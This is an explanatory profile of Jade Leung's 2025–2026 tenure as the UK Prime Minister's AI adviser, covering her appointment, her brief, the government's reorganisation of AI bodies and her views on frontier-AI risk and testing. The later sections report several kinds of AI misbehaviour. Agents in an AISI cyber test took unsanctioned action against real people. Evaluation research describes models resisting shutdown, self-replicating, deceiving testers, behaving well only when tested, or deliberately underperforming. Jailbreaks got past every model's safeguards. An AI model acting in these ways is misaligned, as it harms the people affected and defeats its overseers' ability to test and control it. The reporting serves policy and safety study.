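# Jade Leung as the UK Prime Minister's AI Adviser: appointment, brief and stated views

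## The adviser's post and Leung's appointment in August 2025

Jade Leung, an engineer by training and a specialist in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), was AI adviser to the UK Prime Minister from August 2025 to September 2026. Keir Starmer appointed her, and she stayed on for the first ten weeks under his successor, Andy Burnham. Throughout, she was also Chief Technology Officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable ("frontier") AI models for serious risks. She had earlier worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts for part-time advisory ones. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. Three weeks later Burnham was still looking for a new adviser, according to EconoTimes'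 *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited The Guardian.

### An office without powers

The Prime Minister's AI adviser has no statutory powers. The adviser cannot make rules for AI companies, give orders to a government department or compel a developer to hand over a model for testing. Leung's predecessor, the technology investor Matt Clifford, held the post as a direct ministerial appointment, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2024), defines as an appointment by ministers to a non-statutory office, usually a short-term advisory one. Feryal Clark, then a minister in that department, told Parliament in January 2025 that the government had "directly appointed" Clifford (Parallel Parliament, *Matt Clifford*, 2025). It is less clear whether Leung was appointed in the same way. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung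 as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) does not specify the type of appointment, but it does not give her any legal authority.

Clifford and Leung both reported directly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State who ran DSIT, so their advice went straight to people who could act on it.

The post grew out of Clifford's one-off role as the Prime Minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, appointed him in August 2023. Clifford was best known as co-founder of Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people starting technology companies. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists his summit role as ending on 2 November 2023 and his place on AISI's advisory board as starting the next day.

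Clifford stayed on when Labour came to power in July 2024. That month Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State, asked him to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for using AI to raise growth and improve public services, according to Kyle's statement in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The government published the plan on 13 January 2025 and made Clifford the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser the same day. The job was unpaid, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), and centred on carrying out the plan he had written. He had been helping prime ministers with AI for a year and a half by then, but DSIT's register shows no adviser's title for him before that date, so the post was formally seven months old when Leung took it over.

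Sources differ on when Clifford left the post because he announced his departure in June 2025 and left at the end of July. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* puts his exit in June, while Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* has June under the headline and July in the text. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*, reported the announcement on 20 June. The Stack's *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down* gave the end of July as the leaving date, with Clifford citing "purely personal reasons", and MLex's *Jade Leung appointed as UK prime minister’s AI adviser* (2025) gives the same date. DSIT's register, last updated in February 2025, shows an end date of 12 January 2026, but this was the planned end of a one-year term, of which Clifford served a little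 over six months. The Stack saw no obvious successor when he announced his departure.

### The AI Security Institute

The successor came from AISI, where Clifford had a seat on the board. AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyber-attacks or commit fraud. The institute belonged to DSIT throughout Leung's time under Starmer. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the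 department at the centre of government, according to the institute's official page.

AISI is unusual mainly because it employs technical staff who test models themselves. DSIT had one AI researcher when the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in Whitehall in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had more than thirty, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In April 2024 they ran tests on publicly available models, measuring whether a model could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological harm, and how well it could act on its own. They also tested the safeguards that developers build in to make models refuse dangerous requests, and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat those safeguards, worked. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

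The institute also tests some models before their developers release them. Cavanaugh and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compare this to crash-testing a car. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the AI company Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

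That access depends on the companies' consent, so AISI has to stay on good terms with the firms whose products it examines. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI policy. Because AISI depends on the firms' consent, a senior official's past at one of them could matter.

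### Leung's career before Number 10

Leung earned a first-class degree in civil engineering at the University of Auckland in 2015 and won a Rhodes scholarship the following year. She also has a master's degree in environmental policy from Cambridge. She turned to AI at Oxford, where she completed a doctorate in 2019 with a thesis on who would govern the technology.

While still working on her thesis, Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's *Jade Leung* credits her with co-founding the group and helping to lead it as Head of Research and Partnerships. BusinessCloud dates that job from 2017 to 2020. She was working on AI governance when the field was young, and did so for several years before joining a company that builds AI.

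She joined OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser and became its governance lead in June 2022. The OECD's *Jade Leung*, a profile from those years, also lists her as a partner at the investment firm Apollo Projects and an adviser to several start-ups. In October 2023 she left OpenAI for the British government.

Leung probably joined AISI in October 2023 and became its Chief Technology Officer in the first months of 2024, though AISI may have hired her with that job in mind. In the institute's progress report of May 2024, Hogarth, who was then its head, lists her appointment as Chief Technology Officer among the things it had done since February, and adds that she had joined the previous October. TIME's *Jade Leung*, published in September 2024, says instead that she quit OpenAI to become Chief Technology Officer, and most reports of her appointment as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser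 repeat this.

TIME's Billy Perrigo described her as building up AISI's staff and overseeing the design of tests for whether models could help people carry out cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Other, more speculative tests examined whether an AI system could escape its designers' control. By September 2024 AISI had completed two pre-release model tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perrigo also reported that Leung took a large pay cut to join.

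### The announcement and its reception

10 Downing Street announced Leung's appointment as the Prime Minister's new AI adviser in a press release on 15 August 2025. Her brief was to help the country "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on a very large scale. She would report directly to Starmer and to the Secretary of State, then Peter Kyle, and split her time between Number 10 and AISI.

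The release did not give the length of Leung's term, her salary or the number of days she would spend in each place. It included no quotations from Starmer, Kyle or Leung, and did not mention OpenAI.

Journalists emphasised that Leung had worked at OpenAI. Markson's (2025) report for Civil Service World on 18 August, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, had a typical headline. Data Centre Review and Tech.eu also led on her time at the company, as did UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* and National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She had left OpenAI almost two years earlier and had since worked in a government testing body. The articles generally explained this, but the headlines alone could have suggested that Starmer had hired her straight from the industry. None of these reports presented her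 past as a problem, and Data Centre Review said her experience of AI safety and governance would probably be important in shaping policy.

Clifford's was the only reaction from a named person to appear in several reports. He called it "a superb appointment (and a major upgrade on the last AI adviser…)", referring to himself. UKTN also quoted him praising her experience in "frontier labs, VC and government" and predicting that she would help make the UK "an AI winner". "VC" may refer to her work at Apollo Projects. Clifford was well placed to judge her because he had sat on AISI's board while she worked there, but this also makes his praise a colleague's view and little evidence of what people outside that circle thought.

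No MP, industry body, campaign group or AI safety researcher appears to have published a criticism or formal endorsement of the appointment. This may be partly because Parliament was in its summer recess.

There were clear grounds for an objection. OpenAI was among the companies that agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on safety testing, so Leung's institute had dealings with her former employer. On 21 July 2025, less than four weeks before her appointment, OpenAI (2025) had announced a partnership with the UK government to speed up the use of AI, which Kyle signed for the government. Leung would now advise him and the Prime Minister on AI while remaining a senior figure at the body that tests the models. The release did not mention her financial interests or whether she would stand aside from decisions involving OpenAI. None of this is evidence of a conflict that affected her work,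 but one might have expected somebody to ask about it, and it seems nobody did in print.

Before Leung, Clifford had also combined the adviser's post with a role at AISI, as a member of its board, so ministers had already accepted the principle. In his terms of appointment, which describe him as the institute's Vice-Chair, DSIT stated that it did not expect the two roles to conflict. Leung's case went further, because a Chief Technology Officer is involved in the testing itself and a board member mostly is not.

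Clifford's own appointment drew much more criticism, because of his financial interests. In January 2025 the newsletter Democracy for Sale revealed, in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that he had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a fund that invests in AI, while writing the government's AI plan. DSIT had not published this in his register of interests, although the newsletter understood that he had told the department. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption called the story "clearly deeply worrying". Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and given no advice on any AI company. He also held shares in dozens of firms. DSIT's conditions barred him from making new investments in AI during his term and required him to try to sell his stake in Faculty, an AI company. He had sold it by February.

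Leung had no comparable list of investments on the public record for journalists to go through, and she was moving from one government job to two, which probably explains much of the difference.

The concern about advisers and AI companies came back a year later, again over Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, the government's agency for funding ambitious research. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to it. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), does not mention Leung, who was then in her last month as adviser.

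## How Leung's brief differed from Clifford's, and what came of it

When the government made Clifford its AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025, it published a short job description. When it appointed Leung seven months later, it published three sentences, the first of which only announced the appointment. To work out what her job was, one has to compare those sentences with Clifford's job description and look at what ministers later said she had done.

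### The two briefs

Clifford was to work with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit and bring together a team from Number 10 and the department to carry out the Action Plan. The government's announcement of his appointment listed four duties. He was to advise on policies to grow the British AI sector and spread the use of AI across the economy, on attracting talented people and leading entrepreneurs to the UK, and on strengthening "sovereign" AI capability, roughly the country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. He was also to act as an ambassador on AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies.

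The UK government gave Leung no such list. She was to make the UK the leading nation on the benefits and impacts of transformative AI, and to work closely with the Prime Minister to "harness the technology" for economic growth and the Plan for Change, Starmer's programme for government.

| | Clifford, January 2025 | Leung, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Opportunities Adviser | AI adviser |
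| Purpose | Seize the opportunities of AI and build the UK's AI capabilities | Unlock the benefits of transformative AI and prepare for its impacts |
| Duties | Four | None listed |
| Action Plan | Advise ministers on carrying it out | No mention |
| Reports to | Prime Minister and Secretary of State for DSIT | The same |
| Pay | Unpaid | No mention |
| Other public posts | Chair of ARIA, member of AISI's board | Chief Technology Officer of AISI |

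The difference in pay probably has more to do with the two people's circumstances than with the job. Clifford was an investor giving some of his time. Leung already had a senior government post and kept it, so she presumably kept her salary too.

The missing duties matter more because without them it is hard to say whether Leung did the job well, or even which parts of Clifford's work she took over. With Clifford's list, anyone can check whether entrepreneurs came or whether businesses took up AI, but Leung's brief contains almost nothing specific enough to check.

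The word "impacts" is also vague. Data Centre Review paraphrased it at the time as "risks", and most readers who knew Leung's background would have read it that way, but it could equally cover lost jobs or strain on the electricity grid. Neither announcement contains the words "risk" or "safety".

### A growth job or a wider one?

There is a good case that Leung inherited a job focused on economic growth. The line under the headline of her announcement mentions only "unlocking the benefits of artificial intelligence", and the results it promises are economic. The Action Plan still needed carrying out, and the government did not say that anyone else would take on Clifford's duties. Data Centre Review presented her appointment in the context of the government's move from strategy to delivery on the plan. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, recalls that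 Starmer made growth his focus and repeatedly said it would depend in part on AI, so anyone advising him on AI was likely to spend a lot of time on growth, whatever their background.

Changes to the title and brief suggest that the job widened. The government dropped the word "Opportunities" from the title and added preparation to the brief, whereas Clifford's four duties were all about getting more AI into the country or more out of it. "Transformative AI" is a term from Leung's own field of AI governance for systems whose effects could rival those of the industrial revolution. Preparing for that kind of change involves more than fixing a shortage of data centres. The choice of Leung also suggests a wider job. Starmer chose the technical head of the body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and left her in that job, when he could have picked a founder or investor as another champion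 for British AI companies.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because Clifford also had links to AI safety, having sat on AISI's board and helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. Even so, the wider reading fits the two texts better. On the growth reading, "prepare for the impacts" adds nothing to the brief, and governments do not usually rewrite a job title for no reason. But it is a single phrase, and what Leung did in the post is better evidence.

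### What ministers credit her with

When Leung gave up the post in September 2026, the Cabinet Office credited her with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI and with supporting work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more specific, thanking her for building up AISI, for "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine" and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country.

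Leung began working on AISI almost two years before she became the Prime Minister's adviser, and she did that work as an official of the institute. The named achievements of her time as adviser are therefore the zones and the Ukraine deal.

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government offers data centre developers quicker planning decisions and help getting power. The idea came from Clifford's Action Plan, and the government named the first site, at Culham in Oxfordshire, when it published the plan in January 2025. Leung therefore inherited the policy. She may well have helped extend it to other parts of the country, as Narayan's words suggest, but he did not say what she did.

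It is also too early to call the policy a success. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July that, by the government's admission, some data-centre projects faced fifteen-year waits for a grid connection. Industrial electricity cost three times as much in Britain as in America, and 80 per cent of the country's working data-centre capacity was still in London. These figures describe the whole industry rather than the zones in particular, but slow grid connections are one of the main problems the zones are supposed to solve.

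The agreement with Ukraine is more recent and concerns defence. Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, it makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI on data from the war. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield supply the data, which show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. The Jerusalem Post, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, reported that the platform grew out of a set of five million labelled images. Such images are valuable because a model needs many examples to learn to recognise a target, and few countries can collect them from real combat.

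In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved in pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that can detect intruders at a UK defence site. The two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots in another.

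The agreement may be looser than the word "deal" implies. The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* follows the Ukrainian presidency in calling it a joint declaration. Governments generally use joint declarations to state intentions without binding themselves.

It is unclear how much of this was Leung's doing. The British press release quotes Burnham, Narayan and the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, but does not name her. News reports add little because they relied on official statements. The Kyiv Independent's *UK gains access to Ukraine's AI battlefield data* (2026), for example, cites the British defence ministry. Narayan's tribute a month later appears to be the only public evidence that Leung had a part in it.

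His word carries some weight because he was a minister for AI both before and after Burnham took office, and so was well placed to know who had done the work. Press releases also normally quote ministers and leave out advisers. The agreement already included pilot projects when the leaders signed it, five weeks after Burnham became Prime Minister, so officials had probably started on it under the previous government. That would fit with a role for Leung, who served under both governments. But farewell tributes are usually generous, and "securing" could mean anything from leading the negotiations to advising on a draft.

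If Narayan is right, Leung's record looks more like Clifford's agenda than the wording of her brief would suggest. The zones came from Clifford's plan. Narayan called the Ukraine agreement "AI sovereignty in practice" when it was signed, and strengthening sovereign capability was one of Clifford's four duties. The only item on Narayan's list that is mainly about risk, AISI, belongs to Leung's other job.

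She may still have given substantial advice on risk, because a private warning to the Prime Minister leaves no public trace, unlike a new site or a signed agreement that ministers can announce. The Cabinet Office also said that in her new roles she would "continue to provide strategic advice on AI safety and security", so she had evidently been giving it. Leung most likely took on much of Clifford's growth agenda and added advice on security. Nobody outside government can say how she divided her time between the two.

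### The reorganisation of July and August 2026

During Leung's last ten weeks in the post, in the week of 20 July 2026, Burnham became Prime Minister, and he abolished DSIT almost at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, reported that most of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. Liz Kendall, who had followed Kyle as technology secretary, left her post. Leung now reported to a new Prime Minister, and the post of technology secretary, to which she had also reported, no longer existed.

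Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, though Ball points out that he did not become a full member.

On 24 July Burnham launched the AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government. Its purpose is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and better public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It was modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit with strong backing from the Prime Minister. Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023, became chair of the AI Taskforce days after stepping down as science minister. He reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the Taskforce answers to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. In August Ollie Ilott,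 a director general (one of the highest civil service ranks), was appointed to run the Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Burnham also moved AISI into a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, along with the Taskforce and Number 10, so both of Leung's jobs were now in the same organisation.

The government presented all this as a promotion for AI. Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, said in a ministerial statement that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", so policy on them should run through every department. Critics saw a risk of confusion. Ball described AI policy as the most fragmented part of the new arrangement. The business department has AI adoption, AI preparedness and frontier technologies, the culture department has the government's AI incubator, and the centre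 has AISI and the Taskforce. Ball doubted that Narayan would oversee much of this day to day, and warned that Burnham might have spread AI policy "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it". One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he expected to get nothing done before September or October.

The Cabinet Office did not mention Leung or the adviser's post when it announced the Taskforce, so it is unclear how the two were meant to fit together, but they certainly overlapped. Clifford's main task had been to help carry out the government's AI plan, and there was now a unit for that, with a chair who had his own direct line to the Prime Minister. The business department was now also responsible for "preparedness", the newer half of Leung's brief. An adviser could still be useful, perhaps more so, since somebody had to keep track of all the parts. But while Leung had been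 the obvious person for a Prime Minister to call about AI a year earlier, she no longer was.

### Leung's change of roles

The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that Leung was leaving both her posts. It described them as full-time, even though she was supposed to be splitting her time between them.

She became Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. Burnham said that Britain was "better prepared for both the opportunities and challenges" of AI thanks to her, and that he was delighted she would continue her work in government.

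Her new titles are narrower than the old one. As the Prime Minister's adviser she covered growth, public services and security, while both of her new government roles are about safety and security, her long-standing specialism. The Taskforce's published remit in July was mostly about growth and public services, so a security adviser also added a focus it lacked.

### The search for a successor

The Cabinet Office said that Burnham would appoint a new AI adviser "in due course". A month later, according to a summary by EconoTimes on 22 October, The Guardian reported that he wanted someone to help the government prepare for the effect of AI on the workforce, amid worries about junior jobs in professional services, especially for new graduates. This person would also advise Burnham on frontier AI and on the use of AI in public services.

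This job differs from both earlier ones. Clifford's brief treated AI as a source of growth and did not mention lost jobs. Leung's mentioned "impacts" without specifying them. Now the impact on employment comes first, and growth has apparently become someone else's responsibility, since Burnham was also looking for a separate adviser on growth and macroeconomic policy. Both hires were part of a wider effort to fill gaps that Starmer's departure had left in the Number 10 policy unit. If the report is accurate, the AI adviser's role has changed in under two years from promoting the technology to helping the country cope with it. But that is a large conclusion to draw from a second-hand summary, and the government does not seem to have published a brief of its own.

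It also does not seem to have appointed anyone by early December 2026, so Burnham has had to take his advice on AI from elsewhere. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and set out four principles for an international discussion. He said that his position came from AISI and from conversations with the AI companies and other world leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also read out parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote it as AISI's directors. Leung, by then the institute's Vice-Chair, was not named as an author.

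## Her views on frontier AI risk and how to test for it

Leung's best-documented views on AI risk date from before she advised the Prime Minister. She set them out most fully in April 2025, when she spoke as AISI's Chief Technology Officer on a panel at the RSAC Conference, a large annual cyber-security event in San Francisco.

### The trend-line argument

ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two* reports that Leung told the conference AI capabilities were "moving faster than safety and security" and that people working on the problem felt they were "barely keeping up". She thought the capabilities of the models of the day were "not quite there yet" as far as severe risk was concerned. But she said "it's not just the snapshot that matters, it's the trend line that matters", and that the trend lines were steep.

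The distinction matters for policy because governments are slow. A minister who looks only at the snapshot sees models that cannot yet do severe harm and may reasonably wait, while one who looks at the trend must consider what models will be able to do by the time a response is ready. Suppose a new law takes two years, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, the rate AISI later estimated for cyber work. Models would then handle tasks eight times as long by the time the law came into force. If the doubling took two years, the tasks would be only twice as long, and waiting would be much less risky.

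Leung's argument would be weaker if progress flattened out, if safeguards improved fast enough to close the gap, or if models kept getting better at tests without becoming more useful to people who want to do harm. She gave no figure for the slope and no date by which she expected severe risk, so one cannot test her remarks strictly.

Her description of the snapshot matched what others saw at the time. At the same conference, Sandra Joyce of Google said that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used the company's Gemini models to research targets, polish phishing messages and get help with malicious scripts. Google had not seen them develop any fundamentally new kind of attack. But John Flynn of Google DeepMind, who sat on Leung's panel, thought the most serious attackers probably ran models on their own machines, where companies could not watch them, so the snapshot may have been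 incomplete.

### How well companies test

On the same panel, Leung said that many AI companies were adopting dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone do it. She said these were very hard to do well and that people underrated how far testing was still an "evolving science", according to ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*. Some companies had built substantial teams, she said, while others had not yet staffed theirs. She declined the host's request for an example. She thought testing needed "an order of magnitude more effort".

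Literally, that means ten times as much, but she did not say whether she meant money, staff or tests, and she probably just meant far more. The technical head of a testing body would be expected to call for more testing, but Flynn described a similar problem from inside a company. His team ranked models by how well they resisted attacks and found that the rankings did not always match the risks the models showed after release.

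Leung had sounded more confident about her own institute seven months earlier. In September 2024 she told TIME that AISI was "the best single place" to have a model evaluated across a range of frontier risks. She was describing AISI as it was then, not as it is today. The field was very young, and AISI had done very little pre-release testing. Her claim is consistent with what she said at RSAC, because the best tester in a new field can still be far from good enough.

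### From a test result to a decision

The thinking behind these tests goes back to Leung's time at OpenAI. In February 2023 she helped to organise a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. That May she co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) with 20 others from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, GovAI, several universities and elsewhere, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She is listed sixth. The paper is good evidence of a position she was willing to sign, but outsiders cannot tell which parts she contributed.

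The paper is concerned with harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do, and the paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyber-attack, deception, help with weapons, building new AI systems and spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, for example whether it resists being shut down, pursues goals nobody gave it, or gives malicious users dangerous help.

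A model can be very capable and well behaved, or badly behaved and too weak to do much damage, so developers need to test both its abilities and its behaviour. As a cautious rule, the paper suggests that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. They should release such a model only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended.

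To inform a decision about a new model, a company could test whether it would help an untrained person make a virus. One group would write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, with the model's help, and another would write one using only the internet. AISI has run a study like this, and found that people using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, for instance, just over half would succeed with the model.

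The company now knows that the model has a worrying ability, though a protocol is still a long way from a weapon. To find out whether the model would give the same help to someone with bad intentions, it next asks experts to pose as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. If they succeed in ten minutes, the company should hold back the release, strengthen the safeguards and test again. If they need many hours, it might release the model to a few vetted laboratories, watch how they use it, and widen access as evidence of safety builds up.

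The same result matters for other decisions. The company should guard the model more closely against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. It should also report what it found to outsiders. If it was about to train a larger model in the same way, it has a reason to delay, change the method or train a smaller model.

The paper doesn't set a limit on how much help to a novice is too much, so someone still has to make that judgement. It also calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Testers may miss an ability that users discover months later, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only for the test. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, which the paper compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

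### What she said as adviser

Leung said very little in public about frontier risk during her 13 months as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser. Her only statement on record from that period appears to be a short quotation in a press release of 18 December 2025. There seems to be no public speech, interview or evidence to Parliament in which she set out her own view of the risks.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests on more than 30 models. In the accompanying UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung said that no government body had yet published more robust evidence of the pace of frontier AI. She said the findings showed both the technology's "extraordinary potential" and the importance of independent evaluation "to keep pace". Leung was also one of the report's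 many authors (D’Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025).

This is a milder form of the trend-line argument. She still said that progress was fast and that testing needed to keep up, but she no longer said that safety was falling behind. That may reflect the conventions of a government press release more than a change of mind. The UK government said the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, but it intended to use the findings to inform policy, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

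She seems to have said nothing publicly on the subject since she gave up the post. The Cabinet Office quoted Burnham and Narayan, but not Leung, when it announced her new roles.

### How the trend has held up

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, six months after Leung spoke at RSAC, and the trends in it are as steep as she said.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
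|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Length of cyber task models could complete half the time | Under ten minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | Worse (2022) | Up to 60% better |

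In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task, the kind that usually requires a person with ten years' experience.

Progress then sped up. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin, although AISI was not sure whether this marked a new, faster trend.

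The exact rate of improvement depends partly on how the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the 4.7-month figure is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time within a fixed computing budget. AISI has since shown that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast frontier models appear to improve. The results would still show improvement under any plausible budget.

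The other half of Leung's claim, that capabilities are outrunning safety, is harder to assess because the two have no common unit of measurement. One AISI result seems to count against the claim. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later, roughly forty times as long.

However, that comparison involves two models in one of the best-defended areas. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and basic, widely known techniques worked on some recent ones. More capable models were hardly any better protected than weaker ones. Capabilities were improving almost everywhere, but safeguards improved mainly where companies had put effort into them, which bears out Leung's remark about uneven work across the industry.

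Safeguards also do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber work, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Within about half a year, an unguarded model may be able to do what the best-guarded model can do today. The shorter gap leaves governments less time to prepare and makes the snapshot a poorer guide.

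The 2025 results were more reassuring about what models tend to do than about what they can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, though its methods could have missed some cases. In July 2026, however, agents in an AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Shevlane and colleagues had warned about this kind of accident.

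In a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, AISI's leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell, made an argument close to Leung's but with higher stakes. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. They warned that capabilities could outrun oversight, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

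Leung had spoken generally about AI capabilities outpacing safety work, but the directors were worried about a specific feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. There is evidence that the loop has started. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was written, says that progress could also slow down.

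The letter supports Leung's view but does not independently confirm it, because it came from the institute whose technical work she had led until two months before. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has no such tie to her, had reached a similar conclusion earlier that month. It said the most capable models were advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks".

### Whether test scores predict harm

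The best objection to all this is that a trend in test scores doesn't establish a trend in harm. AISI's tests are mostly short, tidy tasks, whereas a real attack involves many steps, and failing at any one of them can end it. In AISI's own tests, models asked to carry out a nine-stage attack on a simulated computer network increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. Models could also find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

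Persuasion is another example where test scores alone would have suggested a worse outcome than AISI found. Larger models were better at changing people's political views, but AISI also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot came away no more misinformed than people who used ordinary internet searches.

AISI has checked some of its scores against real-world results. It tried a selection of AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, and in its internal studies novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Its tests may also understate what models can do, since a determined attacker can spend more time and computing power on a model than AISI does. Two weeks' work on the software around one model raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points.

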